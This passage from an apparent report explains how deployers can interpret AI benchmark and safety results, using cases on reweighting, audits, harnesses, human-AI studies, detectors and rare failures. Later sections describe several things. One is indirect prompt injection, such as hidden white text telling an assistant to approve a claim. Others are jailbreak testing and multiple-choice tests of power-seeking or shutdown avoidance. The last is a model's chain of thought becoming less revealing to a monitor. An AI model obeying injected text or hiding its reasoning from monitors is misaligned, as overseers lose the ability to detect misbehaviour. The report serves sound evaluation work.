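| X gets at most 90% of the rest of C right, its accuracy on forms | 30–70% |
| Appeals are at most 15 points harder than the rest of C | 60–70% |
| Appeals are exactly as hard as the rest of C | 70% |

The most defensible step is often to assume only that appeals are no easier. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) recommends assumptions like this, about the direction of a difference but not its size, as a middle course between wide bounds and strong assumptions. A caseworker may be confident that appeals are harder without being able to say by how much. But the caseworker should be judging what is hard for the assistant, not what is hard for people.

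Limits on the size of a difference narrow the bounds further. In the breast cancer example, Manski assumes that heavy drinking doesn't reduce the risk, which puts a heavy drinker's risk at 9% or more. If the doctor also believes that the risk for other women is at least 8%, a heavy drinker's risk is at most 37%. An assumption about one group limits the possible values for the other because the two have to average to the published figure. Similarly, the office's assumption that accuracy on the rest of C was at most 90% raised the lowest possible accuracy on appeals from 10% to 30%.

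Published averages alone can sometimes show that an assumption is false. Manski estimates how long 50-year-old American men with and without high blood pressure will live, using life tables that don't record blood pressure. If life expectancy depended on blood pressure but not on race, the tables for Black and white men would imply 41.0 more years without high blood pressure and 7.3 with it. Both figures are outside the bounds, so the assumption must be wrong. He instead assumes that high blood pressure doesn't lengthen life, and that white men live between 0 and 2.5 years longer than Black men with the same blood pressure status. This narrows the range for Black men with high blood pressure from 14.3–38.5 years to 14.7–22.9, and for those without it from 18.1–35.4 to 29.4–35.4. A deployer with reports on two similar test populations could check its own assumptions this way.

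Many reports break results down by one condition at a time, with one table for languages and another for task types. A deployer who needs results for one task in one language faces the subgroup problem again. *Partial Identification of Personalized Treatment Response with Trial-reported Analyses of Binary Subgroups* (2022) examines medical trials reported this way and finds that the bounds for patients with a particular combination of characteristics are typically wide and sometimes almost uninformative. It warns against loose extrapolation from the separate tables, but finds that credible limits on the differences between groups can make the tables useful.

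Unknown subgroup results can make a settled comparison uncertain again. Suppose the office has the mix of 30, 20, 30 and 20%, and all its requests in other languages concern appeals. Y's 82% in C is consistent with 46% to 100% on appeals. X's expected accuracy then ranges from 57.5% to 84.5% and Y's from 71.4% to 87.6%. Uncertainty about the mix partly cancelled out because both assistants face the same mix, but uncertainty about appeals does not, because X may be good at them and Y bad, or the reverse. Y could be anywhere from 30.1 points ahead of X to 13.1 points behind.

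The worst-case rule and minimax regret both favour Y here. Manski adds that someone who can divide cases between two options may reduce the maximum regret further by using both. The best share for Y is its largest possible lead divided by the sum of the two largest leads:

30.1 / (30.1 + 13.1) = 70%

If the office sent a random 70% of its requests to Y and 30% to X, its maximum regret would be 9.1 points instead of 13.1. But it would be certain to send some requests to the worse assistant. It would also have to pay for two products and explain to claimants why similar requests were treated differently.

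### When is it worth auditing the local mix?

Sorting a sample of past requests to measure the local mix helps a deployer choose an assistant only if the result could change the choice.

Suppose the office thinks it equally likely that its mix is the test mix or the mix of 30, 20, 30 and 20%.

| | Test mix | Mix of 30, 20, 30, 20% | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 87.5% | 75.5% | 81.5% |
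| Y | 85.8% | 82.2% | 84.0% |
| The better one in each case | 87.5% | 82.2% | 84.85% |

Without an audit, the office should choose Y and expect 84.0% accuracy. After an audit, it would choose X if the local mix matched the test mix and Y otherwise, for an average of 84.85%. The audit therefore adds 0.85 points, or 85 more correct answers in 10,000 requests. An office that would otherwise trust the published average and choose X would gain 3.35 points from the audit, but it could gain 2.5 of those points by switching to Y without an audit.

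The odds matter as much as the accuracies. If the test mix has a probability of 10%, the audit adds only 17 correct answers in 10,000, because the office would almost certainly end up with Y anyway. The gain is greatest, at about 136, when the probability is near 80% and the office has little reason to prefer either assistant. Gans finds a similar pattern for users who can learn where a system is reliable before they rely on it. In his model, this knowledge is most valuable to someone who is exactly undecided about using the system for everything. That person gains about 0.34, where a perfect answer is worth 1.

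An office that doesn't want to guess the odds of each mix can still set an upper limit on the value of an audit, because an audit can't improve on the current choice by more than that choice's maximum regret. If these are the only two possible mixes, Y can be at most 1.7 points behind X, so the audit can add at most 170 correct answers in 10,000.

The office then has to weigh the audit's benefit against the time it takes. Suppose sorting 200 requests for the audit takes ten hours, and each wrong answer takes up 15 minutes of staff time. At even odds, the audit would save about 21 hours over 10,000 requests but only about 4 hours over 2,000, so it would break even at around 4,700 requests. Counting the harm to claimants who receive wrong answers would lower that threshold. A smaller sample might also be enough. In 50 requests, the office would expect two or three multi-step cases under the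 test mix and ten under the other, which is usually a large enough difference to tell the two mixes apart.

A decision-maker who uses accurate information sensibly can expect to do at least as well as without it, a result that Manski traces back at least to 1967. But an audit can still be a waste of money if the staff already know that D is between 10% and 30% and C is at least 20%, because no result within those limits would change the choice of Y. The office could also skip the audit if it can recognise each kind of request on arrival and can afford both assistants. It could then send simple questions and forms to X and everything else to Y, which would match or beat the better single assistant under every mix.

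The same office may need an audit for a different decision. If it will only introduce an assistant that gets at least 80% right, Y might or might not qualify, because its range is 78.4% to 85%. Better estimates of the shares could show whether it does. Gans also argues that knowing the workflow helps an organisation spend on fixes whose value isn't visible in a public benchmark. An office that finds many multi-step cases could change its web form to require the missing facts from claimants.

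An audit also can't help an office choose between assistants if the office has already signed a contract it can't leave. A new service has no requests to sort until it opens, so an audit will help it choose only if it can still switch assistants afterward.

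## Why can a result for the right kind of task still fail to carry over?

Reweighting and bounds both assume stable conditional performance, for example that X will also solve 40% of the benefits office's own multi-step cases. But the provider measured that 40% on one version of X, with the provider's prompt and tools, on tidy test items, and with no claimant or caseworker involved. If any of these differ in the office, X's accuracy can differ too, even on the same kind of case.

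### The harness

A language model needs software around it, called a harness, that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and sets how many attempts it gets. The deployer's harness may differ from the evaluator's.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

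where M is the model, S is the harness (they call it a scaffold) and C is the context, including the users and the oversight. They imagine two clinics that use the same model. One passes questions straight to it, and the other makes it ask about medications and allergies before it gives any advice. The clinics will get different answers about a drug interaction, and nobody could predict the difference by testing the model alone.

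They then tried four system prompts on three models with 15 medical, legal and technical questions, which gave 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out information that a good answer would need. Two trained coders, who did not know which prompt lay behind each transcript, rated from 0 to 2 how far the answer helped the user to check it. The average ratings for the twelve incomplete questions were:

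| Model | Plain prompt | Ask for missing details first | Propose a plan first | Help the user check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last prompt gave Claude the maximum score on all twelve questions but didn't change GPT-4o's average. Llama did best with the plain prompt, although its differences could be due to chance (p = 0.063). An office that has seen a prompt work well with one model can't assume that it will work with another. The study doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on the harness, because the coders rated how well the answers supported checking, not whether they were correct, and the prompt is only one part of a harness.

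### Repeated runs and untidy inputs

Test items are usually clearly worded and complete, and evaluators often run each one only once. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises tests of 14 frontier models in which Princeton researchers ran each task five times, reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated faults such as a tool that fails to respond. The same agent often got different outcomes on the same task. Agents often coped well with the simulated faults but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong.

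Suppose two agents each have an average success rate of 70%. One always solves the same 70% of tasks, and the other has a 70% chance on every task. If each agent tries every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 70% of tasks, but the second does so on only about 17% (0.7⁵). Staff would therefore have to check everything the second agent does.

Newer models may not be much more reliable. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but the researchers' combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. The evidence covers a limited set of benchmarks, and some of the apparent unreliability came from flaws in the tests. When the researchers removed tasks with wrong answer keys from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

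An average can stay steady while results on individual items change a lot. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, discusses an experiment in which other researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median of 32 comparisons, the average score moved by 0.7 percentage points. Scores on individual items moved by an average of 6.8 points, but gains on some items cancelled losses on others. If the losses fall mostly on one kind of request, an office that receives many such requests will get worse results than the average suggests.

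### People using the system

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared how well three language models did on their own with how well members of the public did when using them. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, decided what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

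| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among the people who used a model. The two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

The transcripts help show where performance was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user supplied more later in only 7 of those. In one extreme case, two people sent nearly identical descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie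 down in a dark room.

Participants also often left the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The number of participants who named a relevant condition was at most about half the number to whom a model had mentioned one.

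Two cheaper tests would not have predicted this. The models usually achieved passing scores on 236 related questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, but in several scenarios they scored above 80% while their users scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

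Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and today's models are much more capable. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit. The participants were also not ill, and a worried patient might describe symptoms more carefully than they did, or less carefully. But getting the right facts from a person is still difficult even when a model knows more medicine. For the benefits office, the closest parallel is the multi-step case with missing facts, where a claimant may not know which facts matter.

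Professionals using a model don't reliably perform as well as the model does alone. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### One sepsis model in several hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers found that the model performed poorly in several validations, including one by Wong, Otles and colleagues in 2021.

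The usual measure, the AUROC, is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside validations. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

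In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own records, and reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

| Health system | AUROC, version 2 | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
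|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20.0% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the sites, and the second did better at every one. Epic's own figures were about right as an average, but Michigan could not have used them to decide where to set its alerts. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

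The last column concerns input quality. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour. If those patients count as missed, the 60% falls to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory, so a hospital's laboratory routine can matter as much as the model.

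Some of the variation between sites may come from their mix of patients. The model did better where more of the sepsis began before admission, which is easier to predict. If the study had reported results for those cases separately from sepsis that began in hospital, a new site might have been able to anticipate part of the difference by reweighting the results to match its own mix. All four systems had also tuned the model, so the study doesn't show how an untuned version would perform. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version of the model and more than 100 still had the first, so a hospital could easily rely on a validation of a version it doesn't use.

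### A claim about use as a chain of inferences

Reynolds gives a general explanation of why such results fail to carry over. A claim that a system will do good work in an office usually rests on several steps: from test items to similar items, then to drafts on real requests, then to work that a person has reviewed, and finally to the consequences. He calls each step a projection, an extension from observed cases to unobserved ones, and whether the step is warranted is a question of *projectibility*. A benchmark is therefore never projectible in general. It can support a claim about further items of the same kind but give a deployer very little evidence about a lawyer's finished memo.

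The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same observations can support conflicting predictions. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each is also "grue", if that word means green for emeralds first examined before some future date and blue for those first examined later. The next emerald examined after that date should be green according to the first description and blue according to the second. Similarly, if a model answers legal questions correctly when given the relevant documents, its answers fit both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at legal questions that come with the relevant documents". Testing it on more questions with documents attached would not show which description is right.

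Each step needs its own evidence, and sound steps may still fail to join. If Warr(C) means that the evidence for an inference C is good enough for its intended use, then

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ after C₁)

Reynolds checks whether two studies overlap by describing each with five fields and comparing them. His example is a law firm that wants to use a benchmark result.

| Field | Benchmark | The firm's use |
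|---|---|---|
| Object | A named version of a model | The model with its legal database, prompts and lawyer review |
| Population | New items written from the same templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's log |
| Conditions | The test's prompt, tools and scorer | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Correct answer | A serious defect left in the final memo |
| Period | Date of the test | The next six months |

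Both columns could carry the label "legal tasks", but they differ in every row, and each difference needs evidence to bridge it.

Suppose that in one study a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the documents, and in another, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own documents. These results don't show that the reviewed memos will be very reliable, because neither study measured missing cases. If the search misses a decisive case in 20% of requests and the lawyers don't look for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos will be seriously defective.

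Something similar has happened with real products. Vendors had advertised some legal research tools as free of hallucinations because they draw on trusted databases. Reynolds cites Magesh and colleagues, who tested legal research tools and found that those from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported information on more than 17% of queries.

Two studies can also match in all five fields and still give the wrong answer together. One might measure how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts, and the other how often reviewers catch a defect. To combine them, a deployer needs

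P(final | score) = Σ P(final | draft, score) × P(draft | score)

where the sum runs over the possible draft outcomes. The second study gives only P(final | draft), averaged over all systems. That is enough if a system's score makes no difference to review once the quality of the draft is known. It isn't enough if better systems make more convincing mistakes.

The benefits office could easily make this mistake. With its mix of 30, 20, 30 and 20%, it expects X to get 24.5% of requests wrong and Y 17.8%. If caseworkers caught 60% of the errors of both, 9.8% of X's answers and 7.1% of Y's would go out wrong, and Y would still be the better choice. If they caught 70% of X's errors but only 50% of Y's, which also averages 60%, the figures would be 7.4% and 8.9%, and X would be better.

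Reynolds acknowledges that an established approach to validating educational tests can already accommodate all of this. He adds a procedure for comparing studies that different organisations carried out separately. Comparing the fields can reveal that two studies measured different things, but someone needs to know the work to suspect that reviewers miss more of one system's errors than another's.

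### Legal drafts and lawyer review

Reynolds demonstrates the procedure with invented results. In the example, an employment law group in Ontario wants an assistant to search its database and draft one-page memos, which a lawyer then reviews line by line. The assistant would answer only whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should get.

The firm takes 200 past requests of each kind that nobody used to develop the assistant. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers list the cases that each memo must cite. A memo is defective if it omits a listed case, if a cited source can't be found, or if a cited passage doesn't support the point. The assistant also writes a second draft of each memo after someone has placed similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. The firm decides in advance to allow a use only if the 95% upper confidence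 limit on the share of defective final memos is below 3% and reviewers catch every citation to a source that can't be found.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Defects removed by review | Firm's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 97% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 96% | Unresolved |
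| Notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | 65% | Defeated |
| Notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | 61% | Defeated |

The second row is unresolved because its upper limit is 3.11%, just above the firm's tolerance. More cases could settle it.

The drafts on notice are only moderately worse than those on termination clauses, but lawyers catch far fewer of their defects. If the firm had measured review on termination clauses and applied the 97% to notice, it would have expected one or two defective memos instead of 18. If it had pooled the two kinds of request, it would have used the combined rate after ordinary search, 4.75%, and so rejected a use that passed the test and underestimated the defects in one that failed.

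The study doesn't confirm that the developer's benchmark predicts good legal memos. The firm tested only one assistant, so it can't tell whether assistants with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defects. For this decision, the firm uses its own results instead of the benchmark. Those results cover only this version of the model and database, so the firm would have to test again after a substantial update.

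### Does an average for open-ended conversation mean anything?

All the calculations so far assume that a deployment has a mix of cases, even if nobody knows what that mix is. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, question this for open-ended conversation. What a person types next depends on the assistant's last reply, the design of the screen, the task at hand and the person's own choices. An analyst can always write down a probability distribution over possible messages, but future conversations need not follow it. Mukundan and colleagues argue that benchmark averages "lack a defensible interpretation as guarantees for the intended use" unless someone can justify the assumptions that connect the test to future use.

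The objection weakens the comparison of X and Y. Y's lead was certain under the staff's rough shares because both assistants faced the same mix, but in a conversation they may face different ones. If X's letters confuse people, X will receive more follow-up questions than Y would, and those questions may be harder than the opening ones. Each assistant would then have its own q, which the office could not learn from last year's emails.

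But Mukundan and colleagues accept averages for a bounded workflow if someone can defend the distribution behind them, and recommend tests of specific scenarios for the rest. They want regulators to require explicit limits on the tasks, users, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a claim covers. The office could limit its claim to the first email in each case, which claimants write before they have seen any reply. It could sort first emails from past cases into strata and score each assistant on whether the whole conversation ended with the right result. Even then, people may write differently once they know that a machine will answer.

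An experiment conducted where the model will be used avoids many of these assumptions, since the users, the interface and the follow-up questions are real. Its result applies to the combination of model, people and workflow that was tested. If doctors correct a model's mistakes during a trial, a good outcome is no evidence that the model would be safe without them. Random assignment also doesn't ensure that the researchers measured the right outcome. Mukundan and colleagues cite a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students, in which access to GPT-4 improved results during practice. When the researchers took it away, those students did worse than students who had never had it. A school that measured only the practice sessions would have concluded that the tool helped students learn.

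### Separating a new population from faulty data

After deployment, an office may see its requests change without knowing why. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* shows how much the cause matters for a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. The researchers made customers less active, deleted the activity data from half the records, or did both. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which measures how well it identifies customers who leave, without using the new outcomes. The table gives the average errors in these estimates on a scale from 0 to 1.

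| Change | Assume nothing changed | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity data deleted | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only how the data are recorded has changed, so it pairs each new record with an old one and keeps the old outcome. Each method works well when its assumption is right, but when both changes happened, both methods did worse than assuming no change.

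The proposed remedy is to reproduce the fault on cases with known answers, then reweight the results to match the deployer's population. Suppose the benefits office's new web form drops the date of birth from half the forms. The office could delete the date of birth from half the test forms and run X again. If X got 60% of the damaged forms right instead of 90%, its accuracy on forms would be 75%, and the office's reweighted estimate would fall from 75.5% to 72.5%. In experiments with simulated faults in real datasets, treating the fault separately from the difference in population generally improved the estimates. But the office has to know which records lost data and how, and the method can't detect a change in how X answers undamaged requests.

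If the office also has checked cases of its own, it can work out how much each cause contributed to a drop in performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) does this with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could happen. For example, the office might find that X gets only 50% of its requests in other languages right, instead of the 70% in the test, while the results for the other strata match the test.

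| What differs from the test | X's accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5% | 0 |
| Mix only | 75.5% | 12 points |
| Accuracy in other languages only | 84.5% | 3 points |
| Both | 69.5% | 18 points |

The change in mix lowers the result by 12 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share of the loss is the average, 13.5 points. The drop in accuracy lowers it by 3 or 6 points, so its share is 4.5. The method needs a correct account of which quantities can change independently, because the same loss can fit different causal explanations, as Zhang and colleagues show. The shares are also the wrong figures for deciding on a repair, since restoring X's accuracy in other languages to 70% would gain 6 points, not 4.5, if the office's mix stays as it is.

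## How should a deployer read published safety results?

A safety result measures how often a system does something harmful, such as helping with a crime, leaking personal data or taking an unauthorised action. Providers usually publish it as a percentage of test cases, like a capability result, but the test cases are rarely a sample of ordinary work. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, OpenAI says it built several tests around conversations its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

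Suppose an assistant's published rate of unsafe replies is 10% in such difficult conversations, and it gives none in other conversations. With that same published rate, the benefits office can expect one unsafe reply per 10,000 conversations if one conversation in 1,000 is that difficult, and 50 per 10,000 if one in 20 is.

### Base rates and false alarms

Many products include a detector, a program that flags harmful requests for staff to check or the software to block. Suppose the office buys one to catch people trying to get other claimants' data. In the provider's tests, it caught 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. How much staff can trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful.

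| In 10,000 requests | One in 10 is harmful | One in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 | 9.5 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 180 | 200 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 84% | 4.5% |

If b is the base rate, s the share of harmful requests that the detector catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

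With a base rate of one in 1,000, staff would check about 22 flagged requests to find one that was correctly flagged, and they might soon stop checking carefully. Half the alarms would be right if the base rate were about 2.1%, or if the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to about 0.1%.

This is reweighting with two strata, harmful and harmless requests. A provider that tests on equal numbers of each can truthfully report that 98% of the detector's alarms were right, but that figure applies only to an office where half the requests are harmful. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because it is about 98% at both base rates in the table, and at the lower one a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. The office therefore needs to know s and f separately.

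It could then try to work out its base rate from the share of requests that the detector flags, r:

b = (r − f) / (s − f)

If the detector flags 209 of 10,000 requests, the formula gives a base rate of about one in 1,000. But if the false-alarm rate in this office is 2.1% instead of 2%, false alarms alone would account for all 209. When harmful requests are rare, a tiny error in the false-alarm rate can make the estimate useless, so somebody has to read the flagged requests.

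The same calculation applies to refusals. An assistant that refuses 2% of harmless requests would turn away about 200 of every 10,000 claimants. OpenAI compares models on both safe handling of harmful requests and helpfulness on legitimate ones. An office that receives very few harmful requests should pay close attention to the helpfulness results.

### Failures too rare for the test

A system that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean 100 failures in 10,000 requests. If a system fails at a rate r, independently each time, the chance that it gets through n uses without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, it would pass 300 tests in a row about 5% of the time. For n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

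A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 97% chance of passing those 300 tests and a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first 10,000 uses. An evaluator would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to rule out a rate that high. The tests would also have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of ten scenarios are closer to ten independent tests than to 300.

OpenAI acknowledges that a rate of zero in one setting doesn't show the model will behave well in others. For example, in OpenAI's results for one set of simulated office tasks, Astra never disrupted a service when it had no instructions about asking for approval, but the rate was 0.3% when it was told to get the user's approval before consequential actions. The instructions are unlikely to have caused the disruptions, so the zero was probably luck.

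### Forecasting rare failures

Evaluators can learn more from a test that found no failures if they measure how close each request came to causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by using a request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might refuse a request 999 times and comply once. Most of the risk tends to come from the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will receive requests with higher ones.

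Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). If extreme scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the highest score expected among n requests rises linearly with the logarithm of n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests in the deployment.

As an invented example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and on the straight line it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or one in 180, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 50.

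To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

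The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, though most of the probabilities were so small that the average difference was under two percentage points. A deployer can use forecasts this rough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to choose between two assistants whose failure rates differ by a factor of three.

For most of this work, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled many answers to each request and counted any that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the most effective request would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also found that the risk across a deployment can be high even if no single request is likely to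 succeed.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to deployers. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into, say, a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Each prompt represents a different deployer. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A provider could use such a forecast to estimate whether some of its customers will see behaviour that didn't appear in any of its own trial set-ups, although a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in real work.

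All these forecasts assume that the test and deployment requests come from the same source and that users don't change tactics. None of the deployments was more than 1,000 times the size of the test. The method requires either the model's internal probabilities or a great many repeated answers, so a benefits office would have to ask its provider for the forecast.

Providers can also replay real work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike purpose-built safety tests, these tasks have a realistic mix of easy and hard cases. But the mix comes from one software company, and OpenAI cautions against treating the result as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. The flags came from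 judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so part of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour.

### Users who look for weak points

Unlike claimants, attackers choose questions because the assistant is likely to get them wrong, so there is no fixed local mix of questions for reweighting the published results.

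Suppose an evaluator tries five kinds of attack on assistant X, 100 times each. Four kinds never work and the fifth works 20 times, so the average success rate is 4%. An attacker who discovers the fifth kind will use nothing else and succeed 20% of the time. If each try is independent, that attacker has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries, whereas the 4% average would give 46%. If the provider then fixes that weakness, attackers will move to another, so the repair itself will change the "local mix" of attacks.

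The best-worst-case rule is more realistic here than in the claimant example, where it looked too cautious because it treated every claimant as having a multi-step case. Attackers can send all their requests to the weakest category, and the worst-category figure shows what they would gain by doing so. But that figure covers only the attacks the evaluator thought of, so a skilled attacker may do better. It can also exaggerate the weakness, because the worst result among many small categories may be partly bad luck.

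Results based on repeated attempts account for attackers who keep trying. OpenAI reports results for different numbers of attempts at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and counts a defence as successful only if every attempt fails. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. A claimant might use white text in a scanned letter to tell the assistant to mark the case as approved. With 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases and against Sol in 27.0%.

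On OpenAI's internal test of the same kind of attack, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. Gray Swan used a different and evidently harder set of attacks. The number of attempts alone doesn't explain the difference, because at OpenAI's rate the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed is only 3.1%. A deployer that saw only one of the two figures would judge the risk very differently depending on which one it saw.

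A deployer can't extend the 8.5% to more attempts without knowing how it arises. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in 45% of cases. If instead attempts always succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the figure for 100 attempts would still be 8.5%. Results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts help to show which case is closer to the truth, because in the second the figure barely rises with more attempts.

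Comparisons between model versions also need care. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks using models instructed to break its earlier models, so it expected the earlier models to do worse. To test more fairly whether Astra is more robust, it took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. People will eventually write attacks against Astra itself, and its score on the old jailbreaks won't show how well it resists the new ones.

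Some testers measure how much effort an attack takes instead of how often attacks succeed. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reports in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that testers at the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got round the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on most kinds of harmful request, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Effort is a sensible measure when attackers choose their own methods, because it doesn't depend on a mix of attacks. However, the result varies with the testers' skill, and once somebody publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it in seconds.

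### The same advice for different people

A wrong sum is wrong for every claimant, but the same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. If the advice is to appeal and wait for a decision, someone with savings can follow it, but someone who can't buy food this week may be seriously harmed by waiting.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for safety ratings. They took topics from Reddit posts and wrote six questions on each of eight themes in health and personal finance, such as managing debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then described imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation, chronic illness and difficulty with technology.

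OpenAI's o3 model rated each answer twice, first for a generic user and then with a client's profile. It used a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), considering how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. Only the profile and the wording that referred to it changed.

| Client's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
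|---|---|---|
| Low | About 5 | 5 to 6 |
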